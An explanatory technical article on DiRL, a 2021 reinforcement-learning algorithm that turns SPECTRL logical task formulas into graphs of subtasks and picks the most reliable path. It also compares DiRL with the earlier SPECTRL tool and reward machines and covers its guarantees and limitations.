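# DiRL: Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications

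## Why write a task as a logical formula, and how did SPECTRL and reward machines learn from one?

DiRL is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it trains an agent, such as a robot, by trial and error. It is designed for long tasks that the user writes as a logical formula instead of a numerical reward. DiRL breaks the formula into subtasks, trains a separate neural network for each subtask it needs, and runs the networks one after another. Kishor Jothimurugan, Suguman Bansal, Osbert Bastani and Rajeev Alur, then all at the University of Pennsylvania, published it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They built it to overcome a limitation of two earlier approaches, SPECTRL and reward machines.

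The standard model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and the probabilities of moving to each next state from every state and action. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action, and here it is usually a neural network. One run produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the agent passes through and actions it takes.

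The agent does not know the probabilities. It has only a simulator, which the tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes as two operations. "Reset" puts the agent in a random starting state, and "step" takes an action and returns the next state. Traditionally, the user states the task as a reward function, which assigns a number r to each step. The learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

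### The nine-room task

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced DiRL, uses a three-by-three grid of rooms as its running example. A robot starts in the bottom-left room, S0. It must reach either the top-left room, S1, or the bottom-right room, S2, and then the top-right room, S3. It must never touch an obstacle, O, in the middle-left room, on the way from S0 to S1. Walls block the direct way from S2 to S3, but the robot does not know this at the start.

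The task can be stated in one English sentence, but writing a reward function for it takes more work. In the slides for their conference talk, Bansal, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) wrote one as a few lines of code with a counter that starts at 0. The function returns −10 if the agent touches O. If the agent reaches S1 or S2, the function sets the counter to 1. If the agent reaches S3 while the counter is 1, the function returns 1 and resets the counter to 0. It returns 0 on all other steps.

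The counter is needed because an ordinary reward function depends only on the current state and action. Without it, the reward function can't distinguish a robot that reaches S3 by way of S1 from one that skipped both corners. So the programmer has to add memory, and the policy also needs access to that memory to choose which room to head for next.

The penalty is hard to set correctly. Suppose a run ends when the robot touches O, and a half-trained policy touches it with probability p and otherwise finishes the task. Without discounting, its expected reward is (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p, which is negative when p exceeds 1/11. The policy then scores worse than a robot that never leaves the first room, which gets 0. If the penalty is instead 0.1 and the run continues after a collision, a robot that touches the obstacle for one step and then reaches S3 gets 0.9, even though the run failed.

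The code also resets the counter to 0 at S3, so the robot can go round again and collect another reward of 1. A policy that completes three laps in half its runs and none in the other half averages 1.5, while a policy that completes exactly one lap in every run averages 1. A user who wanted the task done reliably would choose the second policy. In the worst case, a poor reward can lead to reward hacking, where the agent learns to collect reward without achieving the goal. Jothimurugan and colleagues cite reward hacking as a motive for their work, but their experiments estimate how often the agent completes the task and don't measure reward hacking itself.

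Finally, a single reward of 1 at the end of a long task gives the learner very little information. A robot that moves at random will seldom visit the right rooms in the right order, and until it does, every collision-free run scores 0. The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which gives partial credit for getting closer to a goal, but the designer must then balance that credit by hand too. In their tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute the trouble to confusing the job of stating what the agent should accomplish with the job of choosing reward values that help it learn.

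### The SPECTRL language

A logical specification takes over the first job, because it is a formula that is true or false of a trajectory and so determines whether the agent did the task. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2019) introduced SPECTRL, the language in which DiRL's tasks are written. The name stands for "specifying tasks for reinforcement learning".

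Its smallest pieces are atomic predicates, tests that a single state passes or fails. "Reach x" is true of a state within distance 1 of the point x, and "avoid O" is true of any state outside the region O. The user can define others, and can join them with "and" and "or" into a larger predicate b. Four constructs then build specifications, written φ, out of predicates:

| Construct | A finite trajectory satisfies it when |
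|---|---|
| achieve b | at least one of its states satisfies b |
| φ ensuring b | the trajectory satisfies φ, and all of its states satisfy b |
| φ₁; φ₂ | it splits into a first part that satisfies φ₁ and a remainder that satisfies φ₂ |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | it satisfies φ₁, or it satisfies φ₂ |

"Achieve" and "ensuring" correspond to "eventually" and "always" in temporal logic, the logic of events over time. An infinite trajectory satisfies a specification if some initial part of it does, so a robot that reaches S3 without hitting the obstacle and then backs into it has still completed the task.

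In this language the nine-room task is a single formula:

`((achieve (reach S1) or achieve (reach S2)); achieve (reach S3)) ensuring (avoid O)`

The formula φ requires no counter and no penalty to tune. The learner should find a policy π that maximises Pr[ζ ⊨ φ], the probability that a trajectory ζ produced by π satisfies φ, instead of one that maximises expected reward.

### From formula to reward: the 2019 tool

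The obvious way to learn from a formula is to give a reward of 1 for a trajectory that satisfies it and 0 for any other. For tasks with a fixed time limit, the policy with the highest expected reward is then the one most likely to succeed, but the reward is about as sparse as a reward can be. SPECTRL, the learning tool that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani built on the language of the same name, compiles the formula into a more informative reward.

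SPECTRL starts by replacing the truth values of predicates with numbers, called their quantitative semantics. For each atomic predicate, the user supplies a quantity that is positive exactly when the predicate holds, and larger when it holds by a wider margin. For "reach x" this can be 1 minus the distance to x, and for "avoid O" it can be the distance to O. "And" takes the smaller of two such numbers, and "or" takes the larger.

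Next the tool builds a task monitor, an automaton that tracks progress through the task and has registers for storing numbers. For example, a drone might have to fly to a spot, take a photograph and return to its owner, while avoiding a building and keeping some fuel in reserve. Its monitor has one state for the time before the drone reaches the photo spot, two for the return leg (the second confirms that the constraints still hold) and one for the finished task. Four registers store how well the drone hit the photo spot, how well it hit the owner's position, its lowest clearance from the building so far and its lowest fuel level so far. The reward at the end is the smallest of these four numbers, so it is positive only if the drone met every requirement.

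The tool then extends the MDP so that each state contains the agent's original state, the monitor's state and the register values, which gives the policy its memory. It also adds actions, because a subtask could count as complete at several different moments and the policy has to choose one. For example, a drone just inside the target area may store a better value if it waits until it is nearer to the centre. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani prove that a trajectory satisfies the formula if and only if some sequence of these choices gives it a positive reward.

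That still leaves every unfinished run with a reward of minus infinity. For those runs the tool substitutes a shaped reward:

α + 2C(d − D) + L

Here α measures how close the run came to triggering the monitor's next move, and C is a bound on the absolute value of α. The depth d is the length of the longest path from the monitor's starting state to the state where the run ended, D is the greatest depth in the monitor, and L is a lower bound on the reward of finished runs. Two values of α differ by at most 2C, and each extra level of depth adds 2C, so a run that got deeper into the task never ranks below one that stopped at a shallower stage. A finished run ranks above all unfinished ones.

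The result is one ordinary reinforcement-learning problem for the whole task. The policy has a small network for each monitor state, and a standard algorithm, augmented random search, trains all the networks together on the shaped reward. The theorems concern how the reward ranks individual trajectories, which is enough to preserve the best policy in a deterministic environment. In a random environment, the policy with the highest average reward may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula, so the support for the method there is experimental.

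In its 2019 experiments, SPECTRL had a reported success rate of at least 97% on every task in the benchmark. The tasks were seven formulas, the longest with five goals in sequence, for a point robot with noisy motion on an open plane with one square obstacle. On the two longest formulas, only four in five runs came close to 100%, so the 97% figure is better read as what SPECTRL can learn than as what it learns in every run.

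One of the seven formulas has the same form as the nine-room task. The robot must reach either (5, 10) or (10, 0), then (10, 10), while avoiding an obstacle. It starts at (5, 0), and the obstacle is between it and (5, 10), so (10, 0) is the easier first goal. It is also a good choice, because the plane has no walls and nothing blocks the way from there to (10, 10). The tool scored close to 100% on this formula. No other formula in the set offers a choice of goals, so the benchmark never tested a task where the easier first goal is the wrong choice.

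### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) had meanwhile approached the problem through the reward function. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, they observed that someone has to program this function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learning algorithm. Their reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and determines which reward applies at each stage. It changes state when certain events occur in the environment, which a labelling function detects.

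The machine needs only two working states for the nine-room task, u₀ and u₁. It starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot reaches S1 or S2. When the robot then reaches S3, the machine moves to a successful end state and gives a reward of 1. If the robot touches O at any point, the machine moves to a failed end state and gives no reward. The policy takes both the robot's position and the machine's state as input, so it can act on whether the robot has already reached S1 or S2, which the hand-written code tracked with a counter.

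Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) builds on Q-learning, which estimates a value q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This value is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step to a new state s′ with reward r, Q-learning shifts its estimate towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next actions a′. QRM keeps a separate q function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step.

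Suppose the robot enters S3 before it has visited either corner. In u₀, that step earns nothing. But because the algorithm knows the machine, it can look up what the same step would have earned in u₁, where it would have finished the task, and update the values for u₁ accordingly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) later gave a fuller account in *Reward Machines*. They named this reuse counterfactual reasoning and described a simpler version, CRM, which learns a single function with the machine state as an extra input.

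When the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, QRM and CRM both converge to an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The nine-room robot has infinitely many positions, so a neural network has to replace the table, and the guarantee no longer holds. "Optimal" also means optimal for discounted reward, so with γ below 1, a quick route that works 90% of the time can score higher than a slower one that works 95% of the time.

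The hierarchical variant, HRM, trains a separate low-level policy for each transition between machine states, with a bonus for making that transition, while a high-level policy learns which transition to attempt next. HRM tends to learn faster at first, but it can settle on a suboptimal policy, even when it stores its value estimates in a table, because each low-level policy makes its transition as soon as it can, regardless of what comes next. Toro Icarte and colleagues saw this when a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two marks. CRM completed about nine laps and HRM about six, because HRM reached each mark at full speed and overshot. HRM did best when the robot only had to run straight through a series of marks, where speed does no harm.

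A user can write a reward machine by hand or derive one from a formula. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) showed how to derive one from formulas in several formal languages, including versions of linear temporal logic. The method first turns the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it, and then attaches rewards. For linear temporal logic, the computation needed for the first step can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula, although existing tools work well in practice. Another drawback, according to Jothimurugan and colleagues, is that machines derived this way give sparse rewards. A reward machine can express loops and conditions, which SPECTRL's four constructs cannot, but it has no registers for recording how close the agent came to meeting a goal.

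### The easier first corner

In the nine rooms, both kinds of learner can reach corner S2 more easily than S1, because no obstacle stands in the way. Both corners earn the same credit, since reaching either one advances the task monitor or, in the other method, moves the reward machine above from u₀ to u₁. A learner that happens to reach S2 first therefore has no reason to switch to S1. The 2019 tool's ranking rule strengthens this preference, since a run that reached S2 never ranks below a promising but unfinished attempt at S1. From S2, partial credit based on straight-line distance favours moving towards S3, but a wall blocks the direct route and the learner gets stuck.

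In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 overview, Bansal attributes this failure to the greediness of reinforcement-learning algorithms. That fairly describes HRM, whose low-level policies are greedy by design, but it fits QRM less well. The QRM update carries value back from S3 to the earlier choice of corner, so with a table and unlimited trials it would find the better corner. With a neural network and limited trials, the robot has to get from S1 to S3 often enough to learn that value, and a robot that already tends to visit S2 seldom does. Jothimurugan and colleagues come closer to this more cautious explanation in their 2025 tutorial, where they write that a learner that by chance solves the first subtask the wrong way "might struggle" with the next.

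The formula doesn't describe the walls, which are part of the environment, so it gives no reason to prefer either S1 or S2. The only way to find out which is better is to try the second leg from each.

Bansal divides the methods for learning from formulas into two classes. Specification-to-reward methods, such as the 2019 tool, turn the whole formula into a reward and pass it to a standard learning algorithm. Compositional methods split the task into simpler tasks, learn a policy for each, and combine the policies. Bansal gives DiRL as the example of a compositional method. It represents the routes through S1 and S2 as separate paths in a graph.

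## How does DiRL turn a formula into a graph of subtasks?

DiRL builds a graph of subtasks, which Jothimurugan and colleagues call an abstract graph, from the formula alone, before the agent takes any action. Each vertex represents a set of states for the agent to reach, and each edge represents the subtask of getting from one set to the next without breaking a constraint. Every path from the start of the graph to an end is one way to do the whole task.

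### Vertices, edges and safe trajectories

An abstract graph has six components, written (U, E, u₀, F, β, Z_safe). U is the set of vertices and E is the set of directed edges, which never form a cycle. The agent begins at the initial vertex u₀ and finishes when it reaches any final vertex in F. The map β gives each vertex u a subgoal region β(u), which is a set of environment states. Regions may overlap, and two vertices may have the same region. For example, the graph for a robot that must visit S1, then S2, then S1 again has two vertices for S1. Z_safe contains a set of safe trajectories for each edge, which are the finite trajectories the agent may follow while it carries out that edge's subtask.

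A trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … satisfies the graph if there is a path u₀ → u₁ → … → u_k to a final vertex, and a list of time steps 0 = i₀ ≤ i₁ < i₂ < … < i_k, that meet two conditions:

- At each time step i_j, the agent is in the region β(u_j).
- The piece of the trajectory from step i_j to step i_{j+1} is one of the safe trajectories for the edge between u_j and u_{j+1}.

Suppose the nine-room robot starts in S0, reaches S1 at step 15 and S3 at step 40, and never touches the obstacle. Its trajectory satisfies the graph by the path S0 → S1 → S3, with i₀ = 0, i₁ = 15 and i₂ = 40. It could have passed through S2 before reaching S1, because the edge only rules out trajectories that touch the obstacle. The strict inequalities prevent a single state from counting for two subgoals in a row, even where their regions overlap. The inequality between i₀ and i₁ is not strict because an agent may start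 inside its first subgoal region.

### The four construction rules

There is one rule for each of SPECTRL's four constructs, and DiRL applies them from the innermost part of the formula outwards.

For "achieve b", the graph has two vertices and one edge. The region of the initial vertex is the whole state space, so the subtask can begin anywhere. The region of the final vertex is the set of states where b holds. Every trajectory along the edge is safe.

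For "φ₁ ensuring b", DiRL keeps the vertices and edges of the graph for φ₁ but removes the states that violate b from every region except the initial one. It also limits each edge's safe trajectories to those in which every state satisfies b.

For "φ₁; φ₂", DiRL joins the graphs for φ₁ and φ₂ end to end. It draws an edge from every final vertex of the first graph to every vertex directly after the initial vertex of the second, then deletes that initial vertex. The final vertices of the second graph become the final vertices of the combined graph.

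For "φ₁ or φ₂", DiRL merges the initial vertices of the two graphs and leaves the rest of both unchanged. An agent can enter either graph from the merged vertex, and it can finish at a final vertex of either.

The nine-room formula uses all four rules:

| Part of the formula | Edges so far | Final vertices |
|---|---|---|
| achieve (reach S1) | start → S1 | S1 |
| achieve (reach S2) | start → S2 | S2 |
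| the two joined by "or" | start → S1, start → S2 | S1, S2 |
| achieve (reach S3) | start → S3 | S3 |
| the choice, then S3 | start → S1, start → S2, S1 → S3, S2 → S3 | S3 |
| all of it ensuring (avoid O) | the same four, each limited to trajectories that avoid O | S3 |

The finished graph has four vertices and four edges. Since the robot always starts in S0, the paper labels the initial vertex S0.

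### When the constraint changes partway through

In the nine-room formula a single constraint covers the whole task. The sequencing rule needs more care when the two parts have different constraints. Suppose a warehouse robot has to fetch a box from a loading dock while keeping out of the workshop, and then take it to the office while keeping out of the dock:

`(achieve (reach box) ensuring (avoid workshop)); (achieve (reach office) ensuring (avoid dock))`

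The semicolon lets the trajectory split when the robot reaches the box or at any later point. The box is inside the dock, so the robot can drive out during the first part, when it only has to avoid the workshop, and begin the second part outside. After that it may cross the workshop but may not go back into the dock. If the edge from the box to the office had only the second constraint, every trajectory would break it in the first state, and the task would be impossible.

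While building the graph, DiRL also records each final vertex's terminal trajectories, which are the ones the agent may follow after arriving there without breaking the constraints of the formula built so far. After "achieve b" the agent may do anything. "Ensuring b" removes the terminal trajectories that violate b, and the other two rules keep the terminal trajectories of the vertices that remain final. When the sequencing rule joins two graphs with an edge, a safe trajectory for that edge is a terminal trajectory from the first graph followed by a safe trajectory for the opening edge of the second. In the warehouse, the agent stays outside the workshop for the first part of this trajectory and outside the dock for the rest.

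Longer sequences don't make the edges more complicated, because every part of a formula contains at least one "achieve" and therefore at least one subgoal, so a joining edge only crosses from one part to the next. The paper proves that each edge has either one constraint throughout or two constraints in order, so a program can store an edge as one or two predicates without listing trajectories.

### Why the graph and the formula agree

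The paper's main result about the graph is Theorem 3.4. For every SPECTRL formula φ, an infinite trajectory satisfies φ if and only if it satisfies the graph that the four rules build from φ.

The proof is by induction on the formula φ, starting with finite trajectories. It must show that a finite trajectory satisfies φ exactly when it follows some path to a final vertex and then continues with a terminal trajectory. The paper leaves the steps to the reader, but they are short. For "achieve b", both conditions mean that the trajectory visits a state where b holds. For "ensuring b", both also require every state to satisfy b. For "or", no edge connects the two graphs beyond the merged start, so any path stays within one of them.

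Sequencing is the hardest case to prove. If a trajectory satisfies φ₁; φ₂, its first part follows a path through the first graph and ends with a terminal trajectory, and its second part follows a path through the second graph. The terminal trajectory and the start of the second part together form a safe trajectory for the joining edge, so the whole trajectory follows a path through the combined graph. Conversely, a trajectory that follows a path through the combined graph can be split where the terminal trajectory ends, giving a first part that satisfies φ₁ and a second that satisfies φ₂. The second part may begin in any state, which is why the construction gives initial vertices the whole state space as their region.

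The last step is to extend the argument from finite to infinite trajectories. An infinite trajectory satisfies φ if some initial part of it does, and that part follows a path to a final vertex. Conversely, if an infinite trajectory satisfies the graph, one can cut it off when it reaches the final region. A single state in that region always counts as a terminal trajectory, so the shortened trajectory satisfies φ.

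As a result, a policy has the same probability of satisfying the graph as of satisfying the formula, so the best policy for one is also the best for the other. This holds in stochastic environments too, which the 2019 tool's guarantee did not cover. If DiRL finds a suboptimal policy, the cause is the search or the training rather than the translation from formula to graph.

### Few vertices, but sometimes many edges

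Theorem 3.4 also limits the graph to at most n + 1 vertices, where n is the number of operators in the formula, counting each "achieve", "ensuring", "or" and semicolon. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022), which reuses abstract graphs for tasks with several agents, cites the same linear bound. The nine-room formula has six operators, so its graph could have up to seven vertices, but it has only four.

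The graph always has one more vertex than the formula has "achieve" operators. Each "achieve" creates a graph with two vertices, "ensuring" adds none, and each of the other two rules combines two graphs and removes one vertex.

The theorem has no comparable bound on edges, which can far outnumber vertices, and DiRL has to train a policy for each edge. Suppose, in an example not from the paper, that a robot must pick up any one of five parts and then deliver it to any one of five benches. The formula has ten "achieve" operators, so the graph has 11 vertices. It has 5 edges from the start to the parts and 5 × 5 = 25 from the parts to the benches, for a total of 30. A plain sequence of ten subgoals also has 11 vertices, but only 10 edges. With ten parts and ten benches, the graph has 21 vertices and 110 edges.

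So a small addition to a formula can multiply the amount of training required. DiRL avoids some of this training because it trains an edge only when its search needs it, but it may have to train every edge.

### What the formula leaves out

The graph comes from the formula alone, so it too has no information about walls, distances or the difficulty of a subtask. In the nine rooms it therefore includes the edge S2 → S3, with nothing to distinguish it from S1 → S3. Jothimurugan and colleagues treat such facts as initially unknown edge costs, which DiRL estimates by training.

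Two formulas with the same meaning can produce graphs that are not equally useful for learning. SPECTRL allows "or" inside a predicate, so the choice of corners could also be written as `achieve (reach S1 or reach S2)`. Exactly the same trajectories satisfy this version, and Theorem 3.4 still applies. But its graph is a single chain in which S1 and S2 form one region. Training a policy to reach that region doesn't steer it away from S2, the easier corner, and the graph has no second path to try. The original wording keeps the corners separate, so DiRL can compare them.

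A single goal can cause similar trouble if its region is too large and includes places where the agent gets stuck. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents a way to repair such graphs automatically.

### Tasks the graph cannot express

An abstract graph has no cycles, so every path through it has a fixed number of subgoals. A user can ask for three laps between two points by writing out six subgoals, but can't ask the robot to repeat a lap until some condition holds. SPECTRL also has no conditionals, so a user can't make a subtask depend on what the agent observes. "Or" leaves the choice to the agent, so a robot told to go to the office or to reception may go to reception even when the office is open. In their conclusion, Jothimurugan and colleagues say their approach could be extended to cover both repetition and conditionals.

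Reward machines allow both. The machine for the back-and-forth running task has a loop and no end state, so it can keep giving rewards for laps indefinitely. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that omitting the end states is enough to describe a never-ending task. A SPECTRL formula, however, must become true at some finite time, so it can't express a recurring task such as continually monitoring an area, an example from the 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues. Ambadkar and colleagues suggest that their method could handle such tasks by splitting them into a finite opening and a repeating cycle, but they leave this to future work.

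Other tasks can be written in SPECTRL but produce a much larger graph than the equivalent reward machine. One of the test tasks for reward machines is to collect coffee and mail in either order and deliver both to an office. A reward machine only has to record which items the agent already has. SPECTRL has no "and" for joining whole subtasks, so the direct way to write the task is with a separate branch for each order. For three errands in any order, this takes 15 "achieve" operators and gives a graph of 16 vertices, while a reward machine needs eight states, one for each set of errands already done. With four errands, the graph has 65 vertices and the machine has 16 states.

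## How does DiRL learn the subtasks and choose a path?

DiRL measures how hard each subtask is by training a policy for it and counting how often the policy succeeds. It uses a shortest-path search to look for the most reliable path through the graph, treating less reliable subtasks as longer edges. It has to train the policies during the search because each one needs realistic starting states, which depend on how the agent reached that subtask.

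### From success rates to edge costs

Let P(e) be the probability that the edge policy for e takes the agent safely from one subgoal region to the next. The cost of the edge is

c(e) = −log P(e)

where log is the natural logarithm. An edge policy that always succeeds costs 0, one that succeeds half the time costs 0.693, and one that succeeds once in a hundred tries costs 4.605.

The cost of a path is the sum of its edge costs. Since −log P₁ − log P₂ = −log(P₁P₂), the path with the lowest cost is the one whose success rates have the largest product. DiRL can find this path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths in a graph with no negative edge costs. The edge costs here are never negative because a probability is never above 1.

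Jothimurugan and colleagues give two reasons against the simplest plan, which is to train a policy for every edge, measure all the costs and then run the search. This plan may waste training on edges that no good path uses, and it doesn't specify where each policy should start. If the policy for S1 → S3 is trained from the middle of S1 but the robot arrives close to a wall, the policy may fail because it was never trained from there.

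### The search

DiRL instead trains policies as the search calls for them. It begins at the initial vertex, whose path has no edges and costs 0, and repeats these steps:

1. Among the vertices it has not yet processed, take the one with the cheapest known path from the start.
2. If this vertex is final, stop and return the path policy for that path. The path policy runs the edge policies in order and switches to the next one as soon as the agent enters the next region.
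3. Otherwise, run the path policy for the cheapest path to this vertex many times, and record the state in which each successful run enters the region. These states give the arrival distribution.
4. Train a policy for every edge that leaves the vertex, starting each practice run from the arrival distribution. Estimate each policy's success rate from sample runs, and add the extended paths to the list of known paths.

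At the initial vertex, the arrival distribution is the environment's distribution over starting states. DiRL trains a policy for each edge at most once. On the path it returns, each edge policy was trained from the same distribution of states that it will start from when the path is executed.

### Training one edge

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train an edge policy. The most direct reward is 1 if the run reaches the next region safely and 0 if it does not, so that the expected reward equals P(e). Because this reward is sparse, DiRL's experiments use a shaped reward with two terms. For a step that ends in state s′, it is

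R = R_reach(s′) + R_safe(s′)

The reach term is the quantitative value of the target predicate, as in the 2019 SPECTRL tool. For example, it can be 1 minus the distance to the centre of S3. The safety term is min(0, v), where v is the quantitative value of the constraint, so it is 0 while the constraint holds and negative when the agent violates it. A robot 4 units from the centre of S3 gets a reward of −3 if it is clear of the obstacle, and −3.5 if it is inside the obstacle at a point where v is −0.5.

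Some edges have two constraints that apply in order. On its trip to the office, for example, the warehouse robot had to avoid first the workshop and then the dock. For these edges, DiRL stores one bit that records whether the first constraint has held so far. While it has, the agent receives a penalty only in states that violate both constraints. Once the first constraint fails, the second must hold from then on. The warehouse robot may stay in the dock until it first enters the workshop, but after that it receives a penalty for returning to the dock.

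As with a hand-written reward, the penalty may be too small to stop the robot from clipping the obstacle. A run in which the robot clips it still counts as a failure in the search, because DiRL calculates the edge cost from the share of runs that succeed. A policy that often clips the obstacle therefore gives its edge a high cost, even if the policy earns a high reward.

### The nine rooms again

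The following success rates for the nine-room task are invented for illustration:

| Edge | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| S0 → S1 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| S0 → S2 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| S1 → S3 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| S2 → S3 | 0.02 | 3.912 |

DiRL first trains the two edges that leave S0. S2 is then the nearest unprocessed vertex, at a cost of 0.051, so the search starts with this easier corner, as a greedy learner would. It collects the states in which the robot arrives in S2 and trains a policy to reach S3 from them. The wall blocks almost every attempt, so the path through S2 has a cost of 3.963.

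S1, at a distance of 0.223, is now nearer than S3. DiRL processes S1 next, collecting its arrival distribution and training the edge S1 → S3. This gives a second path to S3, with a distance of 0.223 + 0.105 = 0.328. S3 is the only vertex left and is final, so DiRL returns the path through S1, which succeeds with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The path through S2 would have succeeded with probability 0.019.

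In this example, DiRL trained all four edges, so training on demand saved no work. It saves work when the search reaches a final vertex before processing all the others. If the policy for S2 → S3 had succeeded 90% of the time, the path to S3 through S2 would have had a cost of 0.157. DiRL would then have processed S3 before S1 and never trained S1 → S3.

DiRL can skip more training in graphs with many branches. In the earlier example, where a robot delivers any one of five parts to any one of five benches, the graph has 30 edges. If the robot reaches the first part 99% of the time, a bench from there 97% of the time, and each of the other parts at most 95% of the time, the complete path through the first part succeeds 96% of the time. DiRL then stops after training the five edges to the parts and the five from the first part to the benches. It can't skip any edges when the task is a plain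 sequence of subgoals.

### A lower bound on success

If a path ρ ends at a final vertex, its path policy satisfies the abstract graph, and therefore the formula, with probability at least exp(−c(ρ)), where c(ρ) is the cost of the path (Theorem 4.2 in the paper). For the path through S1, this lower bound is exp(−0.328), or about 0.72.

The proof of the theorem uses only the runs in which the agent completes the edges of ρ in order, with each edge ending the first time the agent safely enters the next region. Every such run satisfies the task, so the probability of satisfying the task is at least the probability of such a run. The probability of such a run is the success rate of the first edge times the probability of completing the remaining edges, given that the first edge succeeded.

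In an MDP, what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's actions, so after the first edge, the rest of the run behaves like a new run that starts from the arrival distribution. The second edge's success rate is defined for this same distribution, so the same argument applies again. Repeating it along the path gives the product of all the success rates, which is exp(−c(ρ)).

The true probability can be higher than the bound, because the agent may complete the task without following the path. A robot heading for S1 might stray through S2 and into S3 without touching the obstacle, which satisfies the formula even if it never reaches S1.

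The theorem holds for bad edge policies as well as good ones. It doesn't guarantee that training will succeed or that the path DiRL returns is close to the best one. It also applies to the true success rates, while DiRL has only estimates. If a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 test runs, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Searching for the path with the highest estimated success rate also tends to favour paths whose estimates are too high.

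### Why the cheapest path may not be the best

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path when every edge has a fixed weight. In DiRL, an edge's weight depends on the arrival distribution, which depends on the route the agent took to reach that edge.

Suppose a cart can enter a region M by two routes, and must then make a sharp turn to reach its goal. On route A, the cart reaches M 90% of the time but often arrives too fast, so the best policy for the turn succeeds only 50% of the time. On route B, it reaches M 85% of the time but arrives more slowly, so a policy could make the turn 95% of the time. The cart therefore completes the task 45% of the time by route A and about 81% of the time by route B.

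DiRL compares the routes only as far as M, where A has the lower path cost (0.105, against 0.163 for B). It therefore trains the turn only from A's arrival states, so it cannot detect that B is better, even with more training on the same edges. The policy it returns succeeds 45% of the time.

Training each edge separately for every path would reveal the difference, but the number of paths can grow quickly. A task with ten stages and two options at each stage has 38 edges and 1,024 paths. Jothimurugan and colleagues call their processing order "an effective heuristic", and they write in their 2025 tutorial that the approach "no longer guarantees optimality".

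A similar loss can occur on a single path, because DiRL trains each edge policy to reach the next region as reliably as possible, without regard to what comes afterwards. HRM, the hierarchical method for reward machines, has the same weakness. DiRL partly compensates by training the next policy from the states in which the agent actually arrives. That policy can learn to recover from a bad arrival if recovery is possible, but it can't change how the agent arrives.

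### Restarts and fixed plans

Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that DiRL assumes it can restart the environment from any state it has already observed. This is easy in a simulator that can save and reload its state, but not possible with a physical robot.

The paper's proposed remedy is to start from an ordinary initial state and run the path policy until the agent reaches the region where practice should begin. If the agent fails on the way, it tries again. The states reached by successful runs have exactly the right distribution, so Theorem 4.2 still applies.

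With this remedy, later subtasks take more steps to train. In a chain of ten subtasks of equal length, the agent must carry out the first nine each time it practises the tenth. Practising each subtask once therefore takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 subtasks' worth of steps instead of 10, even if no policy ever fails. If each policy succeeds 90% of the time, only 39% of attempts reach the tenth subtask.

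The second limitation is that a path policy follows one fixed plan, even though the best next subtask may depend on where in a region the agent arrives. Suppose half of all runs arrive on the west side of a region and half on the east. One exit works 95% of the time from the west and 10% from the east, and the other exit has these rates reversed. A policy that always uses the same exit succeeds 52.5% of the time, while one that chooses by position succeeds 95% of the time. A path policy also can't change its plan partway through an edge, for instance if a disturbance pushes the robot away from S1 and towards S2.

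Jothimurugan and colleagues left this problem to future work. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Jothimurugan still listed both limitations and called the restart assumption a key one.

### What could any algorithm guarantee?

DiRL has no optimality guarantee, partly because of its design and partly because of the problem itself. The usual standard for a learning algorithm is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must, after some number of samples, produce a policy within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the sizes of the environment and the task, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

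Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a formula in linear temporal logic allows an efficient PAC guarantee if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies it.

The argument uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g, has two actions and must eventually reach a state h. One action leads to h with probability p, and the other leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The environments differ only in which action leads to h. An agent that always chooses that action eventually reaches h with probability 1, while one that always chooses the other action never does.

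Until the learner sees a transition out of g, it can only guess which environment it is in. The chance of seeing one within N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 1,000 samples and p equal to one in a million, this is about 0.1%, and for any larger N, a small enough p makes the chance just as low. Yang and colleagues show that the learner needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. With δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples when p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when p is one in a million.

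A deadline removes the difficulty. If the agent has only 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the right action reaches h only about once in 10,000 runs. A wrong guess therefore barely lowers the chance of reaching h, and the learner can safely ignore events too rare to show up in its samples.

In concurrent work, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety tasks, such as never entering the trap, or for tasks of reaching a goal with no deadline. The result rules out any sample bound that does not depend on the transition probabilities, however fast the bound grows. Extra knowledge, such as a lower limit on all the non-zero transition probabilities, can restore the guarantee.

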